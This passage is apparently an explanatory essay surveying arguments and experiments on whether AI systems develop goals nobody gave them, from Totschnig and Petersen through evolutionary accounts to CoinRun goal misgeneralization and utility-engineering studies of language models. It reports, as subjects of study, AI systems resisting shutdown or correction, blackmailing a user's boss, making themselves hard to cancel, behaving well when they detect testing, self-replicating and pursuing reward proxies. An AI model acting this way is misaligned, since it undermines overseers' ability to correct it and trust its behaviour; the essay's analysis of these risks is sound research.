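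A general AI might not foresee a change in its own goals. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that no agent can predict the future perfectly, because a perfect model of reality would be as complex as reality. The AI that runs the umbrella shop might retrain itself on customers' emails to write better replies, and end up caring more about pleasing customers than about money. It would then have a final goal that nobody gave it, without having questioned the old one.

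Dennis adds that an AI may not always choose the action with the highest expected utility. When time or memory is short, it may take the first action that seems good enough. It may also prefer a safe option to a gamble that is better on average. Methods like these help a system cope with a world it can't fully predict, but they also mean it might sometimes change its goal on purpose, even when a perfect calculation would have shown that it shouldn't.

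### Can a goal stay the same while the AI learns?

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an AI could decide what its final goal will be, and so be autonomous in something like Kant's sense of giving oneself the law. Engineers use the word differently, calling a self-driving car autonomous if it can drive without human guidance. Totschnig thinks the standard case against goal revision, which he calls the finality argument, wrongly assumes that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world.

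Intelligence and goals aren't separate, partly because an agent's understanding determines what its goal means. If an AI turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips, it is unclear whether the results would still be paperclips, since there would be no paper to clip and nobody to use them. Specifying an exact shape and size doesn't solve this, because the metre is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and the second, and these terms depend on theories that might turn out to be wrong. Someone who inherited an instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would face a similar problem. They could give up, or try to work out what whoever wrote it would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Totschnig concludes that nobody can foresee how a superhuman AI would understand its instructions, so for practical purposes it would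 be deciding its own goal.

An AI that asks what counts as a paperclip could produce results that surprise everyone, but it is still trying to make paperclips, just as a judge who asks what a constitution means is still trying to apply it. The AI has interpreted its goal without asking whether the goal is worth pursuing.

Totschnig also argues that a general AI would question the goal it was given. He thinks it would understand that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves. A goal without such support would be "irrelevant and moot", so the AI would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values exist in the world or come from reason, evolution or each individual's will. Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever of these views is right.

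He calls this argument incontrovertible, but it conflates what would justify a goal with what makes a goal guide behavior. A man may know that the spider in his bath is harmless and that his fear serves no purpose, and still jump when it moves. Similarly, an AI could know that nothing justified making paperclips and still choose whatever actions would produce the most of them. The argument would work for an AI designed to drop any goal it couldn't justify. Engineers might be able to build one, but an AI could be general without that design.

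Dennis describes a design of roughly this kind, in which an AI might have serving humanity as its highest value and choose more specific goals to suit. It would stop making paperclips once the world had enough of them. Totschnig would presumably say that it still lacked full autonomy, since it couldn't change its highest value. Dennis doubts that this distinction matters so much, because the AI would choose and drop goals so flexibly that many people would call it fully autonomous. If people could set its highest value accurately, they might have an AI that was both autonomous and friendly. Totschnig thinks this is impossible, and believes his argument removes the fear of a paperclip AI but also the hope of a superhuman AI that stays under our control.

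*General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, which summarises a 2025 journal article, reaches a similar conclusion. It says that as AI systems approach general intelligence, they will explore, adapt and develop goals by themselves, which may lead them away from human norms. It calls this divergence "not a design flaw" but a logical consequence of the properties that make open-ended intelligence possible. Developing goals is already one of those properties, so a system with all of them would develop goals by definition. The conclusion needs an argument that no system could be generally intelligent without this property. The AI that handled the frozen pipes while caring only about its owner's bank balance suggests that a system could. *The General Constraining Arguments of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 preprint, concludes more cautiously that, under certain assumptions,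 such systems will at some stage be able to form their own objectives, and that nobody can rule out a loss of control. This is easier to accept, because a system that is able to form its own objectives might never do so.

### Learning what to want

Programmers can't spell out a complicated goal in full. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether a paperclip AI should count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. Since nobody could answer all such questions in advance, the AI would have to learn its final goal. Petersen argues that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it, and that ethics can play a part in that reasoning.

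It isn't obvious how anything could learn a final goal. An AI can test a subgoal by checking whether it helps with some further goal. But if the AI revises its final goal to meet some standard, that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary, and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. His solution is coherence, which means making one's beliefs and the possible versions of one's goal fit together. A goal that both requires and forbids paperclips 20 nanometres long needs repair, whatever the AI's other goals are. Coherence can therefore guide the AI without being a further goal.

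Petersen finds something like this in a method that Bostrom proposes for teaching an AI complicated values. The AI considers many possible utility functions and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. Suppose a paperclip AI gives a probability of 0.7 to the view that only usable clips count, and 0.3 to the view that anything clip-shaped counts. It could make 1,000 clips by using up all the paper, which would leave them with nothing to clip, or make 500 and leave the paper alone:

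- Using up the paper: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 300
- Leaving the paper alone: 0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 500 = 500

The AI leaves the paper alone. But as Petersen admits, the method mostly pushes the problem back a step, because somebody still has to give the AI a criterion for judging which utility function is right.

Petersen argues from coherence to ethics, starting with Parfit's example of a person who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined such a person, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows she will be horrified on the day and will cancel, so she might hire thugs to carry her there. Petersen takes this as a sign that a coherent agent has to treat its future selves as partners. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. He then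 extends the partnership to the people who designed the AI. An AI built to make paperclips would understand why its designers wanted them and would aim to make useful ones. It would also find no sharp line between its designers' goals and everyone else's, and Petersen thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly just the work of fitting everyone's goals together.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and accepts that the argument may not apply to an AI with a goal simple enough to specify completely. Extending the argument to the designers looks like the weakest step. A daughter can understand exactly why her parents wanted her to become a dentist, and feel that she is carrying on the family, without wanting to be a dentist. Coherence doesn't guarantee kindness either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent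 Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Even if every step worked, the AI would end up with a better version of what people already wanted rather than a goal nobody gave it.

### Would moral truths change its mind?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, a superintelligence might discover that paperclips don't matter and stop making them. Häggström accepts that moral realism would defeat most of his case, but only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the moral truth and knowing it would make the agent act accordingly. He calls the combination of these three claims the Moral Realism Tall Order, and is sceptical of it without ruling it out.

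An AI that began with a mistaken morality might only make it more coherent, because a false moral view might be consistent, whereas a false claim in mathematics often leads to a contradiction. This difference weakens an argument sometimes made by people who expect an AI to discover moral truths. They compare those truths with mathematics, and say that an AI clever enough to take over the world would surely know calculus.

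It is just as doubtful that knowing what is right would lead an AI to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has a reason or a motive to do it. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The share would be lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold only a weaker version, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

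Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't protect us. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel the slightest urge to follow it. Strong internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. They can likewise accept that a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, as long as nobody calls what it said a sincere moral judgement. "This is not comforting," Dung remarks. The reply is strong because it shows that we can't predict what a machine will do from a claim about what counts as a moral judgement.

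The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to ethical considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, citing evidence that includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, engineers might be unable to remove an AI's sensitivity to ethics without damaging its intelligence. Dung answers that knowing what is right doesn't entail caring about it. That refutes the view that a superintelligence must be moral, but Railton's suggestion is about how minds would usually develop. Dung says that opponents of the orthogonality thesis would need to show that some abilities can't exist, or can't be learned, without particular final goals, and leaves open whether a superintelligence's broad abilities might be like that.

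A moral superintelligence might not be good for us either. If the right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, it would have a reason to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement felt the most pleasure. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe is used this way and humans and other animals keep the Milky Way.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture an AI's final goal as moving over time through a space of possible goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could settle almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order were true, it would always settle in the same place. There might instead be a moderate number of places where it could settle, and designers would then have to start the AI close to a good one. The AI might end up with a goal that its designers had not chosen and that no moral truth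 required.

### Several goals at once

Most of these arguments are about an AI with a single final goal, such as making paperclips. Even this AI would have to make value judgements, because everything it encountered would be better or worse for that goal. Suppose a new kind of factory had a 60% chance of tripling paperclip output and a 40% chance of ending production for good. On average, output would rise to 1.8 times its present level (0.6 × 3), but an instruction to make paperclips doesn't specify how much risk to accept. The AI would have to judge whether the gamble was justified, but it could make such judgements forever without judging whether paperclips were worth making.

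An AI with several final goals would have more reason to examine them. Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. Suppose the AI in the cold house cares about both warmth and saving money, each for its own sake, and nobody has told it how many dollars a degree is worth. When the boiler fails, it has to compare the two goals. The comparison will also lead it to act, because it already cares about both. It may end up with a ranking that nobody gave it, although people gave it both goals. If its designers had set the dollar value of a degree in advance, it would in effect have had a single final goal with two parts, and comparing them would have been a calculation.

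The case for goal protection is weaker here too. The AI's goal of warmth gives it a reason to keep caring about warmth, but its goal of saving money might give it a reason to care less, so it has no single standard by which to reject the change. The lawyer may have been in the same position all along. If she wanted both a partnership and time with her children, she could have judged one wish by the other, without needing a truth about which was better.

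Some people hope that giving a superintelligence many goals would make it safer, because it would have to weigh many considerations before doing anything drastic. Having many goals could also make the AI harder to predict. Its designers might check that each of a thousand goals was harmless and still not know how the AI would balance them in a situation they hadn't imagined.

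## Do goals come from life and evolution rather than from intelligence?

Unlike the AI in the cold house, which got its goals of warmth and thrift from people, a thirsty antelope has a goal that no one gave it. It walks for hours to a water hole because it would die without water, and because antelopes that stayed put left no young. Some biologists and philosophers think all real goals begin this way, in living things that must act to stay alive. If they are right, whether an AI will form its own goals depends much more on how closely it resembles a living thing than on how intelligent it is.

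In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen traces all values back to the way a living cell sorts what is good for it from what is bad for it. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, Greek for "self-production". A bacterium changes direction when it senses food getting scarcer, whereas a river, which also depends on a supply from outside, does nothing to keep itself flowing in a drought. Even the bacterium's membrane does some of this sorting, by letting food in and keeping poisons out.

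An animal that tests whether berries are poisonous by eating them may die. Natural selection has given animals substitutes for this test, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. Some selectors work further ahead than others. Pain makes an animal back out of a thorn bush, and the sight of thorns lets it walk round the next one.

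### One premise, three conclusions

People have drawn three different conclusions about AI from the premise that only living things have goals of their own, and each depends on a further assumption. If real intelligence requires such goals, today's AI isn't really intelligent. If a machine can be intelligent without being alive, AI could become extremely capable and still have no goals of its own. If general AI has to become much more like an animal, it will have goals of its own.

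The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent*, by Ben Dickson, discusses the neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee's book *Birth of Intelligence*. Genes change too slowly to deal with whatever an animal meets in its lifetime, so evolution produced brains that learn. Lee treats the brain as an agent working for the genes, and AI as an agent working for people. Today's AI solves problems that humans chose. For AI to be truly intelligent, Lee writes, "it must have its own goals" and look for solutions for its own sake. He also thinks people will stay in charge as long as computers don't physically reproduce themselves, because brains, which can't copy themselves either, still serve the genes.

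Lee's first claim is mainly about the word "intelligent". Bryson's definition counts even a thermostat as intelligent, and refusing to call a machine intelligent doesn't change how it behaves. Lee's own comparison weakens his reassurance about what will happen. Dickson notes that brains sometimes pursue rewards that don't benefit the genes, as in addiction. People also use contraception. If a brain can come to work against the spread of its genes without being able to copy itself, an AI might also depart from its users' goals without copying itself.

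Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, expects general AI to have its own motives. He thinks AI researchers have never resolved whether they are building tools for human goals or independent beings. A submissive agent would be obedient, honest and transparent, but an agent that performs well in the real world needs different attributes, including creativity, imagination, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue goals it has generated itself. According to Minai, even a robot waiter would need all of these, because it would keep meeting situations that nobody had planned for. But the same attributes would allow an agent to deceive and disobey, and years of learning could wear away its "factory settings". Minai thinks the most we can hope for is "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all the time, which is all we expect of well-behaved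 people and trained animals.

This conclusion comes partly from Minai's definition of general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment in almost any situation "on its own behalf", with drives that rest on self-preservation. If the charity's research assistant worked only for the charity, it wouldn't qualify as generally intelligent, however many diseases it cured.

The robot waiter is a better argument. If a customer chokes on an olive, the robot has to put down its tray and help, even though nobody gave it instructions for that situation. This takes initiative and a good grasp of what customers need, but it's less clear why the robot must also want something for itself. A human waiter wants to be paid and to go home, but those wishes aren't what make her notice that someone is choking. Minai also lists curiosity among the drives that a successful agent needs, but engineers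 can reward a robot for exploring without giving it a fear of death. He is still right that a system flexible enough to handle surprises can also act in ways nobody expected, whether or not it has any interest in its own survival.

### Why would a machine want power?

Bryson draws the second conclusion. In the Carnegie Council interview, she used loneliness as an example. People find isolation so unpleasant that solitary confinement counts as torture, and guppies, dogs and sheep will also do almost anything to stay with the group. Engineers can make a robot say that it doesn't like being alone, but she said they won't build in the aversion "in the same way". In a 2018 blog post, Bryson wrote that no machine will share human motivations as much as chimpanzees, dogs "or even fish do". She thinks it is spectacularly unlikely that anyone would build a machine that did, though not mathematically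 impossible.

This affects who is responsible when AI does harm. We hold people responsible partly through penalties, which work because people hate to lose money, reputation or the company of others. A machine doesn't mind losing any of these, so Bryson thinks it makes no sense to hold it responsible. AI is an engineered product, like a nuclear power station, and its makers and users must answer for it. She has long thought that people worry too much about "motivated AI" competing with humans and too little about how AI changes what governments and companies can do.

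Bryson makes a good case that AI won't have our social motives, but that doesn't mean it will have no motives. The umbrella AI that kept ordering stock after customers had switched to raincoats had no social motives such as loneliness or pride, yet its goal of 5,000 umbrellas was still a problem. Her view of responsibility holds up even if machines acquire strange goals, because a fine wouldn't deter such a machine either.

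Others apply the same reasoning to power. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, summarises a 2019 argument by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They argue that humans seek dominance because they evolved by natural selection, and that AI didn't, so even an AI that surpassed us in every respect would have no reason to develop that drive. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that intelligence and ambition come together in people because evolution gave us both, but that being clever and wanting to rule are different things. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry offers chess computers as evidence. They have grown stronger for decades, and no grandmaster can beat them, yet they are no harder to control than they used to be.

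Chess computers are weak evidence about general AI because, like AlphaGo, they deal only with a board. Zador, LeCun and Pinker give good reason not to expect intelligence to include a desire for dominance. But an AI without that desire might still seek power as a subgoal, for the reasons Bostrom gave.

### Borrowed values

Heylighen agrees that AI has no drive of its own. A language model produces answers but does not produce itself. If the power failed, it would stop and do nothing to get the power back. He says such systems have "acquired preferences" but not "inherent values", and can at most set subgoals for a goal that a user supplies. People also keep the technologies that serve them well, which should favour submissive AI. He is more worried about flattery, because chatbots that agree with everything have already encouraged some users' delusions.

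Yet Heylighen also rejects a strict split between intelligence and values. In living things the two evolved together, so that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Eyes don't record a scene neutrally, for example, but pick out food and danger. He argues that any intelligence needs a filter like this, because no system can examine every option. In chess, with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns, there are

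30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. An AI that cared only about paperclips and tried to work out everything that might get in its way would never finish the list.

Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they continue a text in ways that are plausible given what humans have written, and so pick up human values along with human knowledge. He says a model asked to design a paperclip factory would therefore never propose human flesh as a raw material, even if the chemistry worked. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

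He is right that an intelligent system needs some way of ignoring most of its options, but that way needn't be humane. AlphaGo can't examine every possible game of Go, so it learned which moves were worth considering in order to win. An AI could presumably learn in the same way what matters for making paperclips. The argument is a good reason to doubt that a single-minded AI could succeed by working everything out from scratch, but it doesn't show that intelligence can't serve a pointless goal.

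The case is stronger for systems that learned from human writing, though Heylighen overstates it. Blackmail is common in novels and newspapers, so it is a plausible continuation of some stories. Heylighen describes a model that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the boss with, and he says that developers need guardrails against such steps. Guardrails would be unnecessary if every plausible continuation were also decent.

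### Does a system have to keep itself going?

A heat-seeking missile destroys itself when it reaches its goal, so a system can have a goal, in the sense used so far, without maintaining itself.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, would say that this uses the word "goal" in two senses. The goals of evolved creatures are drives that persist in every context and go with a sense of self and an urge to survive. The goals of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. Boudry thinks that most stories about AI taking over slide from the second sense to the first. This is a fair complaint about some of them, but a goal can have some features of an evolved drive without the others. An AI could run an umbrella shop for years, under very different conditions, without any urge to survive. Its goal would be persistent and broad but still not much like an animal's.

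Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a true agent's only final goal is its own existence. In his view, a system that doesn't maintain itself has no motivation, so it won't protect itself in order to finish a task unless someone tells it to. Russell had argued that a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Bruiger replies that the machine would also need an instruction to let nothing obstruct its goal.

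He is right about some machines, such as one that follows a fixed list of steps to the coffee shop and doesn't take its off switch into account. But a machine that chooses between plans by their results doesn't need the extra instruction. If it predicts that one plan ends with it switched off and no coffee, and another ends with coffee, it will choose the second.

Survival isn't the only final goal of living things, either. A honeybee that stings an intruder usually dies, and Boudry and Friederich mention parents who risk their lives for their children. Selection favours whatever spreads the genes, and it produces individuals that like sweet things, fear snakes or love their children. Evolution explains why a mother loves her son, but her goal is his safety, not the spread of her genes. Once we separate a goal's content from its history, it is hard to see why only evolution could produce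 goals. Survival may explain how the first goals arose, when nobody was around to install them, but machines have engineers who can do that.

Self-maintenance works better as an account of needs. Boudry describes a moth whose wing markings fool predators. The moth doesn't understand this, but when the trick works, there are more moths with those markings. He argues that a chatbot that misleads someone has no such stake, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the user believes it. Similarly, a robot lawnmower drives back to its charger when its battery runs low, but if it gets stuck under a hedge, its owner can recharge it a month later and it will carry on, whereas an antelope that fails to reach the water hole can't be revived. If a goal is a system's own only when the system itself gains or loses by the result, then today's AI probably has no goals of its own. Heylighen doesn't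 limit that standard to biological organisms, but says engineers are not yet ready to build anything that meets it.

### Could copying and market success replace evolution?

The chatbot would have something like a stake if its success at misleading people led to more chatbots like it. Natural selection doesn't require DNA. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the ten-part definition of AGI, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between AI developers could make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. He expects the most influential AIs to have selfish tendencies because selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

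Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders killed dogs that bit people, or stopped them from mating, and this produced gentle breeds such as spaniels. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to copy and which to scrap. Market competition needn't change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

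But buyers can select for things they don't want. Suppose 1,000 shops each use an AI, and ten of the AIs have a habit of making themselves awkward to cancel, perhaps by keeping the accounts in a form that no other system can read. Each month, owners cancel 10% of the ordinary AIs and 5% of the awkward ones, and replace them with copies of AIs picked at random from those still running. The ratio of awkward to ordinary AIs then grows each month by a factor of

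0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.056

At the start, 10 of the 1,000 shops have an AI that is hard to get rid of. After about 85 months, or seven years, half the shops would have one, even though no owner ever wanted an AI that was hard to get rid of.

Darwin called something like this unconscious selection, and Boudry and Friederich discuss it. Unlike evolution in the wild, this process has a developer who could quickly remove the habit after noticing it. The habit also might not be a goal. It would be one only if the AI found another way to stay in use when someone made the accounts readable.

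Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry reopened the debate in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, which distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people choose what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without that control. Boudry quotes their main objection to comparing AI with farm animals. Farmers select cows for milk, which doesn't make cows harder to control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people control everything else through superior cognitive ability.

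In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders always worked this way until they understood genes. That is true, but an AI, unlike a dog, might behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested.

Researchers also disagree about how near an ecosystem scenario might be. Parasites and arms races have evolved in Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, but researchers keep it sealed off. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found that language models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute reported no spontaneous attempts, but Müller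 and colleagues cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to measure how far a deployed system has acquired the ingredients of evolution, because the line between breeding and an ecosystem is otherwise hard to enforce.

Boudry expects that a drive to survive would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the work on evolvable AI took place, points out that AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Change would then be much faster, but it would also be less blind, and Boudry and Friederich argue that blind selection is what produces selfishness.

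Selection may not require copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, published in October 2026, uses simulations to show that selection can change a population whose members only persist or disappear. If that is right, Lee's test of whether computers physically reproduce is too narrow, because a few long-lived AI services could be under selection simply by staying in business.

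Even uncontrolled selection might not produce ruthless machines. In the simulations in *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-replicating programs could get energy only by solving tasks together, and they evolved strategies that didn't destroy other programs. These were simple programs in a world that rewarded cooperation, so the result shows only that selfishness isn't inevitable.

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that AI agents copying themselves freely, with variation, would be dangerous. Heylighen, who sees little to fear in language models, ends with the same warning, imagining agents that compete with people for the electricity they need to copy themselves. But such agents would acquire their goals by spreading, and they wouldn't have to be very intelligent. Müller and colleagues expect the risk to arise well before AI reaches human ability, and computer viruses already spread without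 understanding anything.

A milder kind of selection happens within a single system during training. Heylighen compares reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to natural selection among organisms. This selection doesn't require anything to copy itself or stay alive. The developers choose the reward, but not everything it strengthens.

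## Does training for competence produce goals that nobody specified?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and a training program adjusts the numbers that control its behaviour to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. These adjustments depend only on the reward, so if two very different internal mechanisms earn the same reward, the reward does not favour the one the developers intended.

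The research assistant that came to value clear results had a faulty reward, because its developers rewarded clear results when they wanted a cure. But a correct reward can also produce the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue something other than what they were rewarded for. They think this can happen only if training is varied enough for the agent to stay competent in the new setting, and if some proxy accompanies the reward in training but not later. Most complicated tasks meet both conditions. Whether the agent learns the proxy then depends largely on whether it is easier to learn than the intended goal.

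### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

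The reward couldn't prevent this because an agent that always ran to the right-hand end would earn as much as one that always got the coin. At 10 points per coin, each would earn 1,000,000 points over one pass through the 100,000 training levels. If 2% of the levels had the coin somewhere else, and the agent running to the end bumped into it in half of those, that agent would miss 1,000 coins and earn 990,000 points, only 1% less. Yet when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

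Varying the target's position slightly in training isn't always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In another experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. But a modest change worked well in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level went on to find coins anywhere.

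Such an agent's success rate can easily mislead us about what it has learned. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a program that chose at random between running right and jumping right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way.

The agent's goal is harder to identify than "reach the end" suggests. Langosco and colleagues altered the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just short of the wall. A visible coin made no clear difference to those estimates. From the same reward, the critic had learned to value the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to keep moving right, and neither had learned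 to value coins.

"Keep moving right" is a goal only in a weak sense. It is more than a fixed routine, because the agent could get past obstacles in levels it had never seen, but Langosco and colleagues don't suggest that the agent represented a goal and searched for plans to reach it. Their result still shows that a system can competently pursue something its developers never asked for, even when they reward exactly what they want.

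Training can turn a subgoal into a goal in the same way. In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. Like Wang's derived goals, the goal of collecting keys outlasted its use, but this agent had probably learned to pursue keys because doing so led to points, without ever working out that they were a means to chests.

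None of these agents was anything like a general AI, and their learned goals came from ambiguous training rather than from cleverness. A general AI needs much more varied training, which would remove many such ambiguities, but it would also encounter many more situations where the remaining ones mattered.

### Does training for success produce wants?

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training for success will produce systems that want things. The first attempt at a hard problem rarely succeeds. A system that notices it is stuck, looks for another approach and keeps trying will solve more hard problems than one that gives up, so training strengthens whatever produces this behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a system wants something in the sense that matters, whether or not it has feelings. They also think developers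 can't yet control what it will want.

Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, defended this second claim in an interview with Rob Wiblin in October 2025, using the example of evolution. A taste for sweet things once helped people survive and have children, so evolution left us with it. Now we make artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without helping us pass on our genes. Similarly, an AI whose training depended on people giving it a thumbs-up might come to want the thumbs-up for its own sake. Harms expects a superintelligence to understand that its makers wanted something else, but this understanding need not change its goals, just as understanding evolution leads few people to try to have as many children as they can.

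Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison and cite earlier work on why proxies do well. An agent with limited experience often does better by the original standard if it pursues something simpler. An animal that tried to work out which meal would give it the most descendants would probably starve sooner than one that just liked rich food.

Developers have a large advantage over evolution because they can change the training when they see a problem coming. Harms suggests that if birth control had existed while our ancestors were evolving, people might have come to find it abhorrent. Evolution couldn't prepare them for an invention that didn't exist yet, whereas the CoinRun researchers could change their agent's training by moving a few coins. But developers can't prepare an AI this way for a situation they haven't thought of, and they can't safely put one in charge of a country to see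 how it behaves.

Another reply is that training produces persistence but not a fixed goal. Suppose developers train an agent on 10,000 tasks, from booking flights to repairing software. A fixed desire for any one result would interfere with nearly all the other tasks, much as always choosing the left door did in the lamp example. Training should therefore favour an agent that pursues whatever the current task requires. It would act as if it wanted to book a flight, but only because someone had asked it to.

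That makes an agent seem unlikely to develop a goal unrelated to its training, such as making paperclips. It gives less reason to rule out goals that are close to the intended one. In most training tasks, doing what the user asked earns the same reward as passing the checks or getting the user to approve, just as reaching the coin earned the same reward as reaching the wall. An agent could learn any of these goals, and people might not notice which one until the goals called for different actions.

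A third reply is that language models don't naturally have goals. They begin by learning to predict text, and *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* describes the result as a simulator, which can imitate characters who have goals but isn't itself a single persistent agent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, add that very few of the ways such a complicated system could behave amount to consistently pursuing one fixed objective, so they don't expect it to do so without considerable effort.

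The LessWrong user RobertM objects, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the same is true of writing grammatical English, which these models plainly do. Training doesn't pick behaviour at random, and AI companies are putting considerable effort into building systems that can solve hard problems over long periods. One of the study's researchers accepted in a reply that nearly every interesting property takes work, but argued that training towards a target should improve a system's aim as well as its persistence, so it is worth measuring which improves faster. That is a fair question, but CoinRun gives reason to be less optimistic, because it shows that an agent can have an almost perfect training record and still be aiming at the wrong thing.

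Harms concludes that developers should train an AI to have only one goal, deferring to the people in charge of it, because any other goal, even a kind one, would give it a reason to resist correction. Harms calls the plan extremely dangerous and says that essentially nobody has tested it. The plan also depends on training that can instil at least one goal accurately.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

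Researchers can find out what a game-playing agent has learned by moving a coin. With language models, they have mostly asked questions instead. *Utility Engineering*, which found that larger models' choices fit a utility function better, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from getting a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to say which of two outcomes they preferred, and repeated the questions with the options swapped, since a model may favour whichever comes first. They then treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average, μ, and a spread, σ. On this assumption, the probability that a model chooses x over y is

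P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and each σ² is 0.5, the number is 0.6, and the model should choose x about 73% of the time. When one set of averages and spreads correctly predicts choices that the researchers held back, the model's answers have some common order.

The order also appeared outside the forced choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. Larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes in which their own preferences would later be reversed. This looks like the goal protection that Bostrom predicted, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that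 present models resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models also tended to give lower rankings to outcomes that would give them coercive power.

Developers surely didn't choose most of these rankings. But as different companies' models got larger, their rankings became more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the models may not have formed the rankings through their own reflection, even if nobody planned them.

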